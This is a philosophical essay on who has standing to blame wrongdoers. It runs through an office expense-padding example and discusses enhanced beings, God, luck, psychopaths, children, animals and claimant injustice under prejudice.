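A defender of this argument has to explain why being inside the circle matters, rather than distance from its centre. Any scale can yield a range property. Everyone over six feet tall shares the property of being over six feet tall equally, but that doesn't make them equally good at reaching high shelves. For standing, a defender can say that the same rule against fraud binds Ana, her colleague and the angel, and that each understands it well enough to be bound by it. If the angel's greater understanding gave it more authority, Ana would have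 to answer fully to the angel but would have only a weaker complaint if the angel cheated her. Yet the angel would wrong Ana by cheating her just as much as she would wrong the angel by cheating it.

That seems a good reply for wrongs as plain as fraud. One might object that answerability comes in degrees. We blame a fourteen-year-old less than an adult for the same lie, and perhaps we should blame an angel more. But being more answerable for its own wrongs does not obviously give the angel more authority over anyone else.

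The American philosopher Allen Buchanan considers a more realistic version of the angel in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). He asks whether people whose capacities biotechnology had raised far above ours would have a higher moral status. If status depends on passing a threshold, such as being able to take part in practices of mutual accountability, they would have more of the relevant capacity but the same status. Buchanan finds it hard to say what a threshold above personhood would be, though he does not claim to have ruled one out. He also warns that equal status may not guarantee equal rights. A society of enhanced people might require more competence for certain rights, much as existing societies let only competent people make certain decisions for themselves.

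Standing to blame is different from moral status, so it might resemble the rights that depend on competence. Suppose enhanced people could detect a subtle kind of wrong in everyday conversation that nobody else could grasp, even after patient explanation. Ordinary people could not properly blame anyone for this wrong, because they could not recognise it. That inability would also excuse them when they committed it, so the enhanced could blame only one another for it. The enhanced would then have standing to blame for more kinds of wrong than we do, but they would not necessarily have more standing than Ana's honest colleague to blame her for padding her expense claims. The same would be true of a machine that judged such claims better than any accountant, provided it was a moral agent.

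### Doing better

The scrupulous colleague's advantage is his record. Todd (2023), in *Let's See You Do Better*, argues that we may criticise someone by a given standard only if we are better than that person by that standard. In his first, non-moral example, Dan, a teenager in an art class, makes fun of Lucy's drawing of a dragon, and she replies, "Let's see you do better!" Dan's criticism stands if he then draws an excellent dragon, but he has to take it back if his dragon is as bad as hers. Todd thinks the same rule applies to blame because to blame someone is to criticise them.

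His baseball example is most directly relevant to recognition. Chase strikes out against a moderately talented pitcher and then watches his teammate Taylor do the same. Chase has just found out how hard the pitches are to hit, so few people are better placed to judge Taylor's batting. It would still be very strange for him to shout at Taylor for missing, and more information would not make it less strange.

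Chase may still *say* that Taylor is a poor batter. Todd discusses a scene from a 1940 film in which Thomas Edison tells a workman that a spring is too strong, and the workman says he would like to see Edison make a better one. Edison replies that "a fellow can tell a bad egg without being able to lay one." Todd agrees, as long as Edison is only pointing out a fault in the spring and not criticising the workman.

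Professionals pose a harder problem. Charlie, a teacher, tells his friend Pavel, who installs kitchens for a living, that the doors in his latest kitchen aren't straight. Pavel can't defend himself by saying that Charlie couldn't do better. Todd answers that Charlie is really criticising Pavel for passing off amateurish work as professional, which Charlie himself never does. This is ingenious, but it makes the rule easy to satisfy. Todd accepts that a vegetarian who sometimes gives in and eats meat may blame someone who eats it without guilt, because the vegetarian at least feels bad about it. The colleague who feels guilty about padding his claims could use the same argument to blame Ana if she felt no guilt. We can get a definite answer from the rule only after we settle what the criticism is about.

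Todd's rule also seems to forbid too much. A blog post, *Let's See You Do Better!* (2024), objects that it would rule out criticism that people have a moral responsibility to make. Suppose the manager pads her own claims but has a duty to reprimand anyone else who does. Todd could reply that the manager may still report Ana or advise her to stop. But if her duty is specifically to reprimand Ana, the rule has to give way, so it is more plausible as one consideration among several than as an absolute ban. The rule also implies that Ana may not blame herself, since nobody is better than herself. Todd is inclined to accept this, though he notes that one could limit the rule to criticism of others. That limit seems preferable, because most of us hope that Ana will blame herself.

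Snedegar defends a similar view of hostile blame, the relative moral status account. On this account, a blamer has standing only if they are better than the person blamed at complying with the particular norm, taking into account how often each has broken it and under what pressure. This is compatible with the moral equality of persons, and people can regain standing by building a better record. Snedegar shoplifted at thirteen and thinks he lacked standing to blame his classmates for shoplifting then, but would have standing to blame his friends for it now.

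The best evidence for the account is that whether Ana can dismiss blame from a colleague who pads seems to depend on her own record as well as his. Accounts based on a fault in the blamer have trouble explaining this, because his fault is the same however often she has padded. But they seem better at explaining why he loses standing at all. The idea that people forfeit rights through their own faults is familiar, whereas the requirement to "be better" looks as if it is simply stipulated. Snedegar finds earlier attempts to support it inadequate. One of them, from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, is that we care less about disapproval from people who are no better than we are. Even if that is true, it does not show that we may dismiss their blame.

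Snedegar's own explanation begins with apology. Someone who apologises lets the victim decide whether to forgive her or keep holding the wrong against her. Snedegar thinks something similar happens when an indignant third party demands remorse. If Ana complies, she lets the blamer decide whether to keep treating her as a wrongdoer. So the blamer claims a position above her, and if he is no better than Ana, he has not earned it. She might still choose to confess in tears to a friend with a worse record than hers, since the friend claims no such position.

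This explains why the comparison matters, but it has an awkward consequence for victims. If Ana lies to a habitual liar, Snedegar thinks she owes him an apology that he has no standing to demand. Darwall would find this hard to accept, because he thinks that if we owe people something, they have the authority to demand it. Snedegar's verdict is plausible for small lies between people who both tell them, but much less plausible if Ana's lie costs the man his savings.

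Even if the account is right, a better record does not give anyone a stronger kind of standing. Someone who has padded once can blame only worse offenders, so the scrupulous colleague can blame more people. But he and the honest colleague are both better than Ana, so both meet the condition for blaming her.

An outstanding record can earn someone moral authority, which Isserow and Klein describe as socially important and precarious. In Snedegar's summary, a moral authority is someone the community looks to for guidance. The accountant and the scrupulous colleague may both have much of this authority, and Ana would be sensible to ask their advice. But an honest newcomer, whom nobody yet has reason to consult, can complain just as properly if Ana cheats her.

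### God's standing to blame

Most theists think God knows everything, never does wrong and is the highest being. If any of these qualities increased standing, God should have more than anyone. Todd, in *Does God have the moral standing to blame?*, asks how God could have standing to blame us for acts in which he is himself involved. This question is related to the problem of evil (how a good and all-powerful God could allow evil) but separate from it. Even if God had an excellent reason to let Ana cheat, we could ask whether he has the standing to reproach her for it.

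How deeply God is involved depends on one's theology. According to open theists, God leaves people free and does not settle in advance what they will choose. His involvement is then a little like that of an employer who hires people knowing that some may cheat. Few people would say that such an employer lacks standing, and Todd thinks that God may have it on this view.

Theological determinists believe that God determines everything that happens, including Ana's decision to pad. Todd argues that God may still have standing if compatibilism is true, meaning that people can be responsible for actions that something else determined. This fits his commitment account, on which involvement in a wrong matters only as evidence that the critic does not care about the relevant values. God might determine a fraud for the sake of some greater good and still be wholly committed to honesty.

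*Theological Determinism and God's Standing to Blame*, a reply to Todd and others, argues that God would lack the standing to blame or punish sins he determines, even if the sinners are free and deserve both. This is easy to accept if we imagine a hypnotist who, for some benevolent purpose, arranges Ana's thoughts so that she decides to pad, and then tells her she ought to be ashamed.

Todd's defender could say that the hypnotist's reproach offends us only because we doubt that Ana was responsible. We can test this by asking whether the honest colleague, who had nothing to do with the hypnosis, may blame her. If he may not, the problem is with her responsibility, but if he may, it must be with the hypnotist's position. Compatibilists who believe that God determines everything have to say that people may blame one another for what God determined. If they are still uncomfortable with God's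 blaming Ana, the natural explanation is that he lacks standing despite his knowledge and perfect record.

### Is a clean record only luck?

The philosopher Gary Watson wrote about Robert Harris, a cruel murderer who was also a victim of terrible early circumstances. Watson felt sympathy when he considered Harris's history, but he also had the more disturbing thought that in the same circumstances "I might well have become as vile". So a critic who understands Harris better may feel less entitled to be indignant with him.

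The history may partly excuse Harris, in which case he deserves less blame from everyone. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a worry that remains even if he is fully blameworthy. If I had done what he did, I would have no standing to blame him. Only luck explains why I haven't done it, and luck surely can't give me standing, so I have none. The encyclopedia calls this a worry about subjunctive hypocrisy because it concerns what the critic would have done. Isserow (2022) and Adam Piovarchy (2023) both discuss what people's vulnerability to circumstances implies for standing.

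As it stands, the argument would leave nobody with standing, because it rules out any standing that depends on luck. The honest colleague may owe his honesty to sensible parents, and everyone who can understand a moral demand was lucky to develop that ability. It would also be grotesque to tell a murdered child's parents that they may not blame the killer because they could have turned out like him.

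A critic's standing may not have to come from a clean record. If moral agents have standing by default, the honest colleague's record only means that he has not lost it, and his standing doesn't have to come from luck. Luck is a bigger problem for the relative moral status account, because Snedegar says that the blamer must have earned an elevated position. If I avoided murder only because I had a happier childhood than Harris, it is doubtful that I have earned a position above him. Snedegar could reply that "earned" means only that I complied with the norm and Harris did not. That avoids the problem but makes it less clear why my compliance should entitle me to his remorse.

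Watson also suggests that indignation at Harris would be self-righteous. A critic can accept this and keep his standing. He can condemn the murders and hold Harris answerable for them without implying that he himself is better by nature.

### "Easy for you to say"

Luck also allows some people to be honest without giving anything up. Suppose Ana's firm takes two months to repay travel expenses, and she pads her claims to cover the interest on her overdraft. A director who pays for everything with a company card tells her that she should be ashamed. "That's easy for you to say," she replies. Maggie O'Brien examines this retort in *Easy for You to Say* (2022). Ana may admit that she did wrong, and she isn't accusing the director of doing the same.

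She may mean that he has no idea how hard it is to wait for the money. That is a complaint about his recognition, and he can deal with it by finding out. He might then blame her less, or still think she should have complained to the accounts department instead of cheating.

She may also mean that his clean record proves very little because nothing has ever tempted him to pad. Snedegar already considers the pressure under which people break a norm, so he could also consider how easily others comply with it. That would narrow the gap between the director and Ana, but it would be odd if it closed the gap completely, since he has complied and she has not.

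Ana's retort comes closest to challenging his standing if she means that he is demanding a sacrifice he will never have to make. He could not answer this by learning more about overdrafts, but a director who waited two months for his own expenses could answer it. Still, he is only demanding that she not steal from her colleagues, and it is hard to see why he must suffer for his honesty before he can demand that. Her complaint would be much stronger if he had introduced the two-month delay, because he would then have helped create the pressure on her.

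Participants in the supermarket study by Ghezae and colleagues did not hold the wealthy critic's comfort against him much. They might have judged him more harshly if he had owned the supermarket and set the wages.

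## Do psychopaths, children and animals have standing to blame?

Nearly all of Ana's critics so far have been adults who can tell right from wrong and care at least a little about it. Psychopaths, children and animals also have moral status, and people can wrong them, but their moral agency is disputed, partial or missing. Their cases test whether a critic needs full moral agency or only needs to have suffered the wrong.

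Philosophers have written very little about whether psychopaths, children and animals may blame others, though they have written a great deal about whether others may blame them. Deigh (2011), in *Psychopathic Resentment*, comes closest to addressing the question, but he argues only that psychopaths can feel resentment, which leaves open whether anyone has to answer to it. The claims below about psychopaths and children as critics are therefore mostly inferred from theories about other questions.

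### Watson, Nelkin and Talbert

Psychopathy is a personality disorder that comes in degrees. Its signs include callousness, manipulation, impulsiveness and a lack of empathy or guilt. Gary Watson thinks psychopaths are responsible for what they do in one sense but not in another. Their cruelty is their own, because they reflect on their aims and endorse the pain they cause. But Watson thinks it makes sense to hold people accountable only if they are open to moral demands, which requires a capacity for mutual recognition that psychopaths lack.

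Watson is discussing psychopaths as targets of blame, but if someone cannot see other people's demands as anything more than pressure, it is hard to see how he could present his own demands as more than that. In her review of the essay collection *Being Amoral*, Kennett reports a related argument by Piers Benn that people without a certain kind of empathy cannot understand what resentment communicates. Such people presumably don't communicate it either.

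Dana Nelkin denies that psychopaths are even cruel. She imagines someone with no moral understanding who enjoys seeing other people have a good time and enjoys bringing it about. She argues that he isn't kind, because he does nothing for their sake, and that someone who merely enjoys causing pain likewise isn't cruel. Such a person fails to respect his victims but doesn't show them the contempt that would make him blameworthy.

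Matthew Talbert, by contrast, thinks you can properly resent a psychopath who injures you to get what he wants, because the psychopath has judged that your pain is no reason to stop. Talbert compares two people who knowingly injure you for the same purpose, without asking whether it is justified. Only one of them could have recognised that it was wrong. Talbert doubts that this unused ability can make that person the only proper target of resentment.

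If Talbert is right, a psychopath may have to answer for wrongs without being able to hold anyone else to account. Talbert's argument concerns only what a victim may feel about a psychopath, so it doesn't show that the psychopath has any authority to blame others. Strawson seems to have expected the ability to answer for wrongs and the ability to hold others to account to develop together, and according to Watson, psychopaths lack both.

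Deigh considers whether psychopaths can feel resentment. On the usual view, which Darwall shares, to resent someone is to see them as having violated a valid demand that one also accepts for oneself. Psychopaths don't regard themselves as bound by such demands, so it seems that they never resent anyone. As Kennett explains, Deigh answers with a fictional psychopath who is angry at being double-crossed, and not just at failing to get what he wanted. Denying that this anger is resentment because it isn't moral would make it true by definition that only moral agents feel resentment.

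Deigh distinguishes three levels of feeling. Resentment for oneself requires only some attachment to particular people, such as one's mates. Indignation for others also requires a sympathetic grasp of their interests. Guilt requires seeing oneself and others as bound by mutual obligations, and Deigh thinks psychopaths lack this. So a psychopath might well resent someone for spending his share of a travel budget, but he would be much less likely to mind if they had spent another person's share.

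### Do psychopaths recognise wrongs?

The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley compared psychopaths to colour-blind people. He thought that psychopaths get by in most of life but that moral values mean nothing to them. If he was right, a psychopath would make a poor critic of Ana simply because he couldn't tell what she had done wrong.

The best-known evidence for moral colour-blindness comes from a task that psychologists first used with children. A researcher describes a child who talks in class and a child who hits another, and asks whether each act would be all right if the teacher allowed it. By about age three, most children say the teacher can permit talking but not hitting. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave a version of this task to ten psychopaths in secure institutions, and reported that they often failed to draw the distinction.

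In *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, Sackris argues that this study cannot support the conclusions philosophers have drawn from it. Only six of the ten psychopaths failed to draw the distinction that the comparison group drew. Surprisingly, they erred by treating rules about talking in class as if no teacher could lift them. Blair himself suggested that they wanted to look reformed. According to Sackris, every later attempt to replicate the result has failed, and a systematic review in 2020 concluded that psychopaths make moral judgments about as well as other people.

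Sackris also offers an explanation for these failures. Brain research has not found a region or a set of emotions that people use only for moral judgment, so he infers that nobody could lose moral judgment and keep the rest of their reasoning intact. This inference is too strong, because a general ability can fail in one area when it receives poor information there. Someone who cannot read facial expressions will misjudge other people's moods and still reason well about train timetables, even if there is no separate faculty for judging moods.

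Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, is less impressed by the failed replications. In one replication, researchers told prisoners that exactly half of the acts on a list were wrong whatever the rules said, and asked them to pick out that half. Psychopaths did as well as the other prisoners. But Levy points out that a prisoner could do this by predicting what most people would say, just as an anthropologist can learn which acts a community calls wrong without believing that any of them are. Levy thinks many psychopaths likewise don't believe the moral judgments they voice. If so, their blame would break Kelp's rule that people should blame only for what they know to be wrong, because knowing something requires believing it.

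Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, describes an attempt to test psychopaths' moral attitudes without relying on what they say. He and his collaborators flashed words such as "murder" at prisoners and measured whether the words primed a negative response within a fraction of a second, too fast for anyone to fake easily. Prisoners low in psychopathy showed the effect, while those high in it showed little or none, although unpleasant words unrelated to morality affected them normally. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that psychopaths can state moral rules without appreciating them. The result suggests that they lack something, but it may not be moral belief, since a detective might stop flinching at the word "murder" after twenty years and still sincerely believe that murder is wrong.

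A larger study suggests that people with psychopathic traits may care less about some wrongs they recognise. In *Are All Types of Morality Compromised in Psychopathy?*, Glenn, Iyer and colleagues (2009) recruited 2,517 adult volunteers through a website and gave them a questionnaire about psychopathic traits. Most also rated how much five kinds of moral concern mattered to their judgments, and about half said how much money they would want to violate each kind if they faced no punishment. Each figure below is the difference in answers, in standard deviations, associated with a psychopathy score one standard deviation higher, after adjustment for age, sex, education and politics.

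| Moral concern | How much it matters to their judgments | Price for violating it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | −0.205 | −0.333 |
| Fairness | −0.158 | −0.438 |
| Loyalty to one's group | +0.122 | −0.252 |
| Respect for authority | +0.018 (not significant) | −0.286 |
| Purity | −0.084 | −0.105 |

The results for loyalty are the most revealing. People with more psychopathic traits gave loyalty slightly more weight than others did when they judged right and wrong, yet they would betray their group for less money. They seem to recognize that loyalty matters morally without being much motivated by it. The results for harm and fairness are less clear, because these volunteers gave these values less weight and also wanted less money to violate them. The volunteers were ordinary internet users describing themselves, and few of them would have met a clinical threshold for psychopathy.

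Godman and Jefferson (2017), in *On Blaming and Punishing Psychopaths*, conclude that the evidence doesn't yet settle whether psychopaths fail to understand what makes an act wrong or understand it and don't care. That seems right, and the answer may differ from one psychopath to another. Godman and Jefferson also argue that if psychopaths resent harm to themselves, they have some concept of that harm and ought to be able to grasp that other people can suffer it too.

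### Knowing without caring

Suppose a psychopath who shares the travel budget with Ana tells her that she ought to be ashamed of padding her expense claims. He knows as well as anyone that the padding was wrong, but he doesn't care about that and is angry only about his share of the money. He files honest claims himself because he expects the accounts department to catch a false one.

He meets all three usual conditions. The money is his concern, he has never padded, and he had no part in what she did. But the theories behind those conditions imply different verdicts on him. The verdicts below are inferences, since these philosophers had other critics in mind.

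| Theory | Does he have standing to blame Ana? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Darwall | No, if he is unable to hold himself to moral demands | Authority depends on second-personal competence |
| Todd | No | He is honest out of fear, not commitment |
| Fritz and Miller | Probably not | He is disposed to blame her but would never blame himself |
| Snedegar | Yes, judging by his record | He has complied with this norm better than she has |
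| Yaure | Yes, if his blame is accurate and proportionate | Standing has no importance of its own |

Darwall's verdict depends on whether the psychopath can't hold himself to moral demands or merely doesn't. If he can but doesn't, he has the competence, so he would have the same authority to blame as any other wrongdoer. Snedegar might also resist the verdict in the table. He thinks a blamer must have earned a position above the person he blames, and one could doubt that someone earns it by behaving well only out of fear of the accounts department.

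Todd and Fritz and Miller seem to come closest to explaining what is wrong with this rebuke. The psychopath wants Ana to feel remorse, which he doesn't feel himself and doesn't value in others, except perhaps as a sign that they will be easier to manage. She could reasonably refuse to show him any.

But suppose he only says "Put my share back." It would be strange for Ana to reply that he has no standing to demand this because he is incapable of guilt. She took money he was entitled to use, he knows how much, and he can tell when she has repaid it. If he lacks second-personal competence, however, Darwall's theory seems to imply that he can't demand even this on his own authority, and that somebody else must demand it for him. Darwall could sensibly amend his theory to allow that a person needs less competence to claim what is his than to condemn a wrong, but he would then be conceding that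 a victim can have some standing without being a full moral agent.

Ana is unlikely to know that her colleague is a psychopath. Godman and Jefferson observe that we often can't tell, and they recommend erring on the side of blaming people who may be psychopaths. By the same reasoning, Ana should err on the side of answering their complaints, since many people who seem cold when they complain are only shy or furious.

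### "You promised"

A father tells his six-year-old daughter that he will take her swimming on Saturday, but spends the day watching football. "You promised," she says. She is right, and she knows what a promise is. Few people would think he could dismiss her complaint by asking, "Who are you to talk?"

Her complaint doesn't depend on her being a good judge of promises in general. R. Jay Wallace holds that the victim of a wrong has "a privileged basis for complaint" that observers lack (quoted in Isern-Mas and Gomila, 2020, *Naturalizing Darwall's Second Person Standpoint*). The girl can also let her father off by saying that Sunday will do. Even her mother can't do that unless she is acting for the girl.

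Suppose the girl then overhears that her father pads his expense claims, and tells him he should be ashamed. She may be right again, and he would do well to think about it. But she only vaguely understands what an expense claim is, and he doesn't owe her the explanation he would owe a colleague. She has standing to hold him to the promise because he made it to her and she understands it, but she doesn't yet have standing to judge adults' conduct in general.

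Many cases fall between these two. If her father breaks a promise to her little brother, the girl understands that wrong as well as she understood the one against her. She can be indignant about it, and her father should probably explain himself to both children. This suggests that children acquire standing to judge others one kind of wrong at a time, as their understanding grows.

The three-year-olds who said that no teacher could make hitting acceptable already understand one kind of wrong quite well. David Shoemaker, whose argument Godman and Jefferson report, thinks psychologists have misdescribed what these children understand. He argues that rules against harm do depend on an authority, namely the potential victim. If one child pulls another's hair, the second child can object, and the teacher can't withdraw the objection for her. Shoemaker is explaining the difference between two kinds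 of rule, not defending children's standing, but his explanation would give a small child some authority long before she could judge anyone's conduct in general.

The girl is harder to fit into Darwall's theory, because he holds that nobody could have a victim's authority unless everyone shared the authority to condemn wrongs. He can say that she is acquiring both gradually, but she seems to have a victim's authority almost completely and the authority to condemn wrongs hardly at all. Isern-Mas and Gomila describe the order of events more convincingly. They think people first hold one another to account within particular relationships, which give each person different degrees of authority over the others. A child makes demands of her parents for years before it occurs to her to make demands of the moral community.

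Her father might reply that she promised to tidy her room and didn't. This would be a good reply if the non-hypocrisy condition applied to her as it does to adults, since most six-year-olds break promises far more often than their parents do. It sounds petty because we don't hold her fully answerable for her lapses, and whatever reduces her blame for them should also reduce their effect on her standing. The reply will be stronger when she is sixteen, because she will be more answerable for the promises she breaks.

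One could also object that the girl has no real standing, and that good parents only pretend she does to teach her how accountability works. Parents do teach this way, as when they scold a toddler for drawing on the wall well before the toddler is fully responsible for it. But the father really did make a promise and break it, so if he apologised only to teach her manners, he would still owe her an apology.

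### Who may complain for a baby or a dog?

Suppose a babysitter lets a hungry baby cry for an hour so she can finish watching a film. She wrongs the baby, whether or not anybody complains. She can tell from the crying that the baby is hungry, but the baby isn't calling on her to justify herself. It would cry the same way if she had spent the hour looking for the milk.

When the parents come home, they have two complaints against the sitter. She broke her agreement with them, which they can resent on their own account, and she neglected the baby, which they can be indignant about on its behalf. They can forgive her for letting them down, but it is much less clear that they can forgive her for neglecting the baby.

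People who speak for a victim also have less freedom to let someone off than the victim would. A six-year-old can release her father from a promise to take her to the pool for any reason, including that she would rather play at home. If a sitter wrongs a baby and the parents let her off because she charges little, they fail the baby too, because they have to use their authority for the baby's sake.

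Parents and guardians usually have the first claim to speak for an infant, as owners do for a pet, because they know it best and have taken responsibility for it. But others must be able to speak for it too, since the parents or guardians may be the wrongdoers. If parents let their baby go hungry, its grandparents or a neighbour may demand that they stop. A spokesperson can lose standing in the same ways as anyone else. If a sitter lets the baby go hungry, an uncle who once did the same and shrugs it off has little standing to blame her. She still owed the baby the same care, and someone else can speak up instead.

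A baby will probably grow up, and at twenty it might learn about a serious wrong it suffered in infancy and complain in person. The complaint would then be the victim's own. A dog will never be able to do this, so those who speak for it aren't standing in until it can speak for itself, and if they say nothing, the wrong goes unanswered.

Animals also differ from psychopaths as targets of blame. Baxter (2017) argues that the most severe psychopaths aren't responsible for ignoring other people's interests, but that those interests still give psychopaths reasons in a way that they don't give animals reasons. So we can say that a psychopath ought not to have hurt someone, even if we excuse him, whereas a dog that bites has broken no obligation. This difference doesn't affect what others owe the psychopath or the dog.

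### Where does the moral community end?

Isern-Mas and Gomila propose that the moral community, in the narrow sense, includes every agent capable of second-personal interaction, which means making demands on others and responding to theirs. They turn Darwall's theory into a claim about psychology. Members must be able to see things from another's point of view, recognise intentions and emotions, show emotions of their own and control what they do. They don't need to be human, and an angry look can count as a demand.

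Isern-Mas and Gomila point out that a chimpanzee might pass a separate test for each of these abilities and still not combine them to make demands. They suggest looking instead for the reactions themselves, such as anger at another animal for breaking an expectation that both share.

Researchers disagree about whether other primates have expectations about how others should behave. The groups led by Kristin Andrews, Marc Bekoff and Frans de Waal think that they do, and that they become angry when others violate those expectations. Michael Tomasello's group thinks that the apparently angry behaviour shows only disappointment or frustration. If a monkey throws away a piece of cucumber after seeing its neighbour get a grape, it may be protesting at unfair treatment, or it may only be disappointed that it didn't get a grape.

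Deigh faced the same problem with his psychopath, who seemed angry at the double-cross and not merely at the loss. We can listen to what people say they are angry about, but with monkeys researchers have to vary the situation, for instance by checking whether the monkey still refuses the cucumber when no other monkey gets the grape. Even if the monkey's anger turned out to be resentment, it would be on the monkey's own behalf. That would be a reason to count the monkey as making a demand, but not to think it could judge how two other monkeys treat each other.

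The proposal explains who makes demands better than it explains whom the demands protect. On this account, a group's norms emerge as its members take turns making and answering demands. Babies and dogs never take part, so a norm against hurting them can emerge only if members care enough to demand it of one another. A group whose members didn't care would have no such norm. This may describe how norms arise, but it can't be the whole reason why hurting a baby is wrong.

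If a babysitter in a bad temper pinches a six-year-old, a baby and a dog, she wrongs all three for much the same reason. Only the six-year-old can say "That hurt. Say sorry," and she has standing to say it even though she is far from being a full moral agent. So being wronged can give a creature standing without full agency, but only if it can make some kind of demand and recognise an answer. The babysitter can also apologise to the baby and the dog, but someone else would have to ask her why she did it.

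## Can prejudice take away a person's power to call out wrongs?

The junior clerk in Ana's office can complain for herself, unlike a baby. She shares the travel budget and meets all three usual conditions on standing, but when she rebukes Ana, Ana laughs and everyone else assumes the clerk is jealous.

Carbonell calls this kind of failure claimant injustice. It occurs when prejudice or inequality undermines a moral agent's ability to make moral claims that others recognize as moral claims. The agent keeps all her capacities, and others still hold her responsible for what she does. They would blame the clerk, for example, if she padded a claim herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts her situation with that of the hypocrite, whose blame people recognize but dismiss, whereas they don't recognize hers as blame at all.

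### When words misfire

This contrast relies on a theory of language that the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin began. He called warning, ordering and promising illocutionary acts, which people perform *in* speaking. Frightening and persuading are perlocutionary acts, which people perform *by* speaking and which depend on further effects.

Hornsby (2003), in *Free Speech and Hate Speech*, describes someone warning a man about a bull in a field. To succeed, she needs him to recognise that she is warning him, but he doesn't have to believe her or leave the field. Austin called this recognition "uptake", and Hornsby calls the background that makes it possible "reciprocity". Hornsby and Langton (1998), in *Free Speech and Illocution*, also discuss an actor who shouts "Fire!" in a theatre that really is burning. If the audience thinks the shout is part of the play, he hasn't got his warning across,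 even though he used the right word, meant it and was heard by everyone.

Hornsby and Rae Langton developed this idea to explain how pornography might silence women. If pornography leads some men not to recognise "No" as a refusal, a woman can say the word, mean it, and still fail to perform the act of refusing. Daniel Jacobson objected that this would absurdly imply that she had consented. Hornsby and Langton reply that nobody consents without intending to, whatever the hearer believes. Similarly, if Ana mistakes the clerk's rebuke for a joke, her mistake doesn't mean the clerk has forgiven her.

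Critics also doubt that these acts need uptake at all. Hornsby, in *Feminism in Philosophy of Language*, admits that people say things like "I warned him, but he didn't realize that I was serious." She and Langton therefore restrict their claim to acts that fully succeed. Alexander Bird argues that a refusal needs no uptake, and Mari Mikkola defends Hornsby and Langton against him in *Illocution, silencing and the act of refusal* (2011). Part of this dispute is about what to call an attempt that nobody recognises, but the speaker has failed to do something she was trying to do whatever we call it.

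### How claimant injustice works

Carbonell adopts Darwall's idea that to blame someone is to address a demand to a person able to accept it. She adds that an adult with that ability may still refuse to treat what is said as a demand because of who is making it. In her view, moral address succeeds only if each party recognises the other's standing.

Prejudice can block this recognition directly, as when a powerful person ignores or misreads a complaint from someone in a group that people like him have never treated as equals. Mutual suspicion and a lack of shared concepts may be enough to cause this, even if he doesn't believe, consciously or unconsciously, that the group is inferior.

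Prejudice can also work through the speaker's own expectations. Someone whose standing has often gone unrecognised may reasonably conclude that others won't recognise it in this setting, or that she has none there. She then says nothing, or complains so awkwardly that the complaint fails as she predicted. Carbonell thinks this may be a sensible way to protect oneself and distinguishes it from low self-worth. A prisoner may think very well of himself and still expect the guards to ignore him.

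A victim's silence can mislead other people too. Onlookers usually have reason to be less indignant if the victim seems untroubled. But the encyclopedia suggests that they may be right to feel more outrage than a victim who keeps quiet because she feels powerless. So the honest colleague shouldn't assume that the clerk has let the matter drop just because she has stopped mentioning it.

Carbonell models claimant injustice on what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls epistemic injustice, which wrongs people as knowers. In one form, prejudice leads hearers to give a speaker too little credibility. In another, people lack the concepts to make sense of what is happening to them, as women did when they faced sexual harassment at work before it had a name. Ana wrongs the clerk as a knower if she doubts the clerk's figures because they come from a mere clerk. If she accepts the figures but cannot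 see the clerk as someone who might call her to account, she wrongs the clerk as a maker of claims.

### Lia Lee and Trayvon Martin

Carbonell's main example comes from Anne Fadiman's book *The Spirit Catches You and You Fall Down* (1997). Nao Kao Lee and Foua Yang were Hmong refugees from Laos who lived in California and spoke no English. Their daughter Lia had severe seizures, and the parents changed or stopped her medicines when they didn't seem to work or had bad side effects. Without telling the parents first, the physician in charge asked a judge to place Lia in foster care, and she was away for nearly a year. Nearly everyone Fadiman interviewed thought this was a well-meant overreaction.

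When the officers came for Lia, her father said nothing to them, but he threatened their Hmong translator. Carbonell infers that he felt able to confront someone of roughly his own social position but not the authorities. Her inference may be right, but the translator was also the only one who spoke his language, and threatening the officers was more dangerous. Carbonell herself says that keeping quiet out of simple fear of retaliation is a different matter.

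A later incident at the hospital is better evidence. After Lia suffered a brain injury at the age of four, the staff tried to tell her father that she was dying. He thought they meant that they wanted her to die or were going to kill her, so he picked her up and headed for the stairs, pulling out her feeding tube on the way. He meant to condemn their callousness and protect his child, but they saw only irrational defiance. Lia lived for another twenty-six years, and her parents cared for her at home. The father did protest here, but the staff failed to recognise it as a protest. His misunderstanding was partly to blame, but the staff's low opinion of the family made it less likely that anyone would ask what he meant.

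Carbonell's other case is the death of Trayvon Martin, a Black seventeen-year-old. George Zimmerman, a neighbourhood watch volunteer, followed and shot him in Florida in 2012, and a jury found Zimmerman not guilty of murder. A friend on the phone with Martin testified that he asked, "What are you following me for?" Carbonell takes this as a demand for an explanation and says we know from how things turned out that it had no uptake.

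The outcome shows only that the question didn't protect Martin. Zimmerman might have understood it as a demand and chosen not to answer. Carbonell insists on the difference between a demand that isn't understood as one and a demand that is understood but has no effect, so she needs evidence about how Zimmerman understood the question. His telephone call provides some. He described Martin as suspicious and said "they always get away", which suggests he saw Martin as a suspect rather than as someone who might be owed an explanation.

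### How much must the hearer recognise?

Hornsby and Carbonell both make success depend on the hearer, but they require different things. The table applies their accounts to Ana's possible responses.

| Ana's response to the clerk's rebuke | Does it succeed as a rebuke for Hornsby? | Does it succeed as moral address for Carbonell? |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks the clerk is joking | No | No |
| She knows it is a rebuke but thinks a clerk has no right to make one | Yes | No |
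| She thinks the clerk may rebuke her but denies that she cheated | Yes | Yes |
| She admits that she cheated | Yes | Yes |

Much prejudice probably takes the form in the second row. Ana may laugh because she knows the clerk is telling her off and finds that funny. Hornsby distinguishes uptake from taking a speaker seriously, and says that uptake requires very little of an audience. Carbonell instead groups demands that people ignore, misinterpret, underestimate, reject or silence. Austin's theory explains why a misinterpreted demand fails, but someone has to understand a demand, at least roughly, to reject it.

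Carbonell could reply that making a demand involves claiming authority, so Ana hasn't really taken up the clerk's demand if she doesn't think the clerk has that authority. But a private who mistakes a real general for an impostor has still received an order, even if the mistake excuses him for disobeying it. Likewise, the clerk may have made a genuine demand that Ana wrongly refuses to honour. That refusal is still an injustice to the clerk as a maker of claims, though it isn't the same as not being heard.

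### Is an unheard demand still valid?

Carbonell distinguishes having moral standing from having others recognise it. She uses this distinction to answer an objection she considers under the slogan "Moral standing is in the eye of the oppressor": if moral address fails whenever the powerful refuse to recognise a speaker, they might seem able to abolish her standing by despising her. Standing may rest on a person's dignity or on her competence with moral reasons, and other people can't take either away by wishing. Darwall likewise holds that a person's authority doesn't depend on whether anyone respects it.

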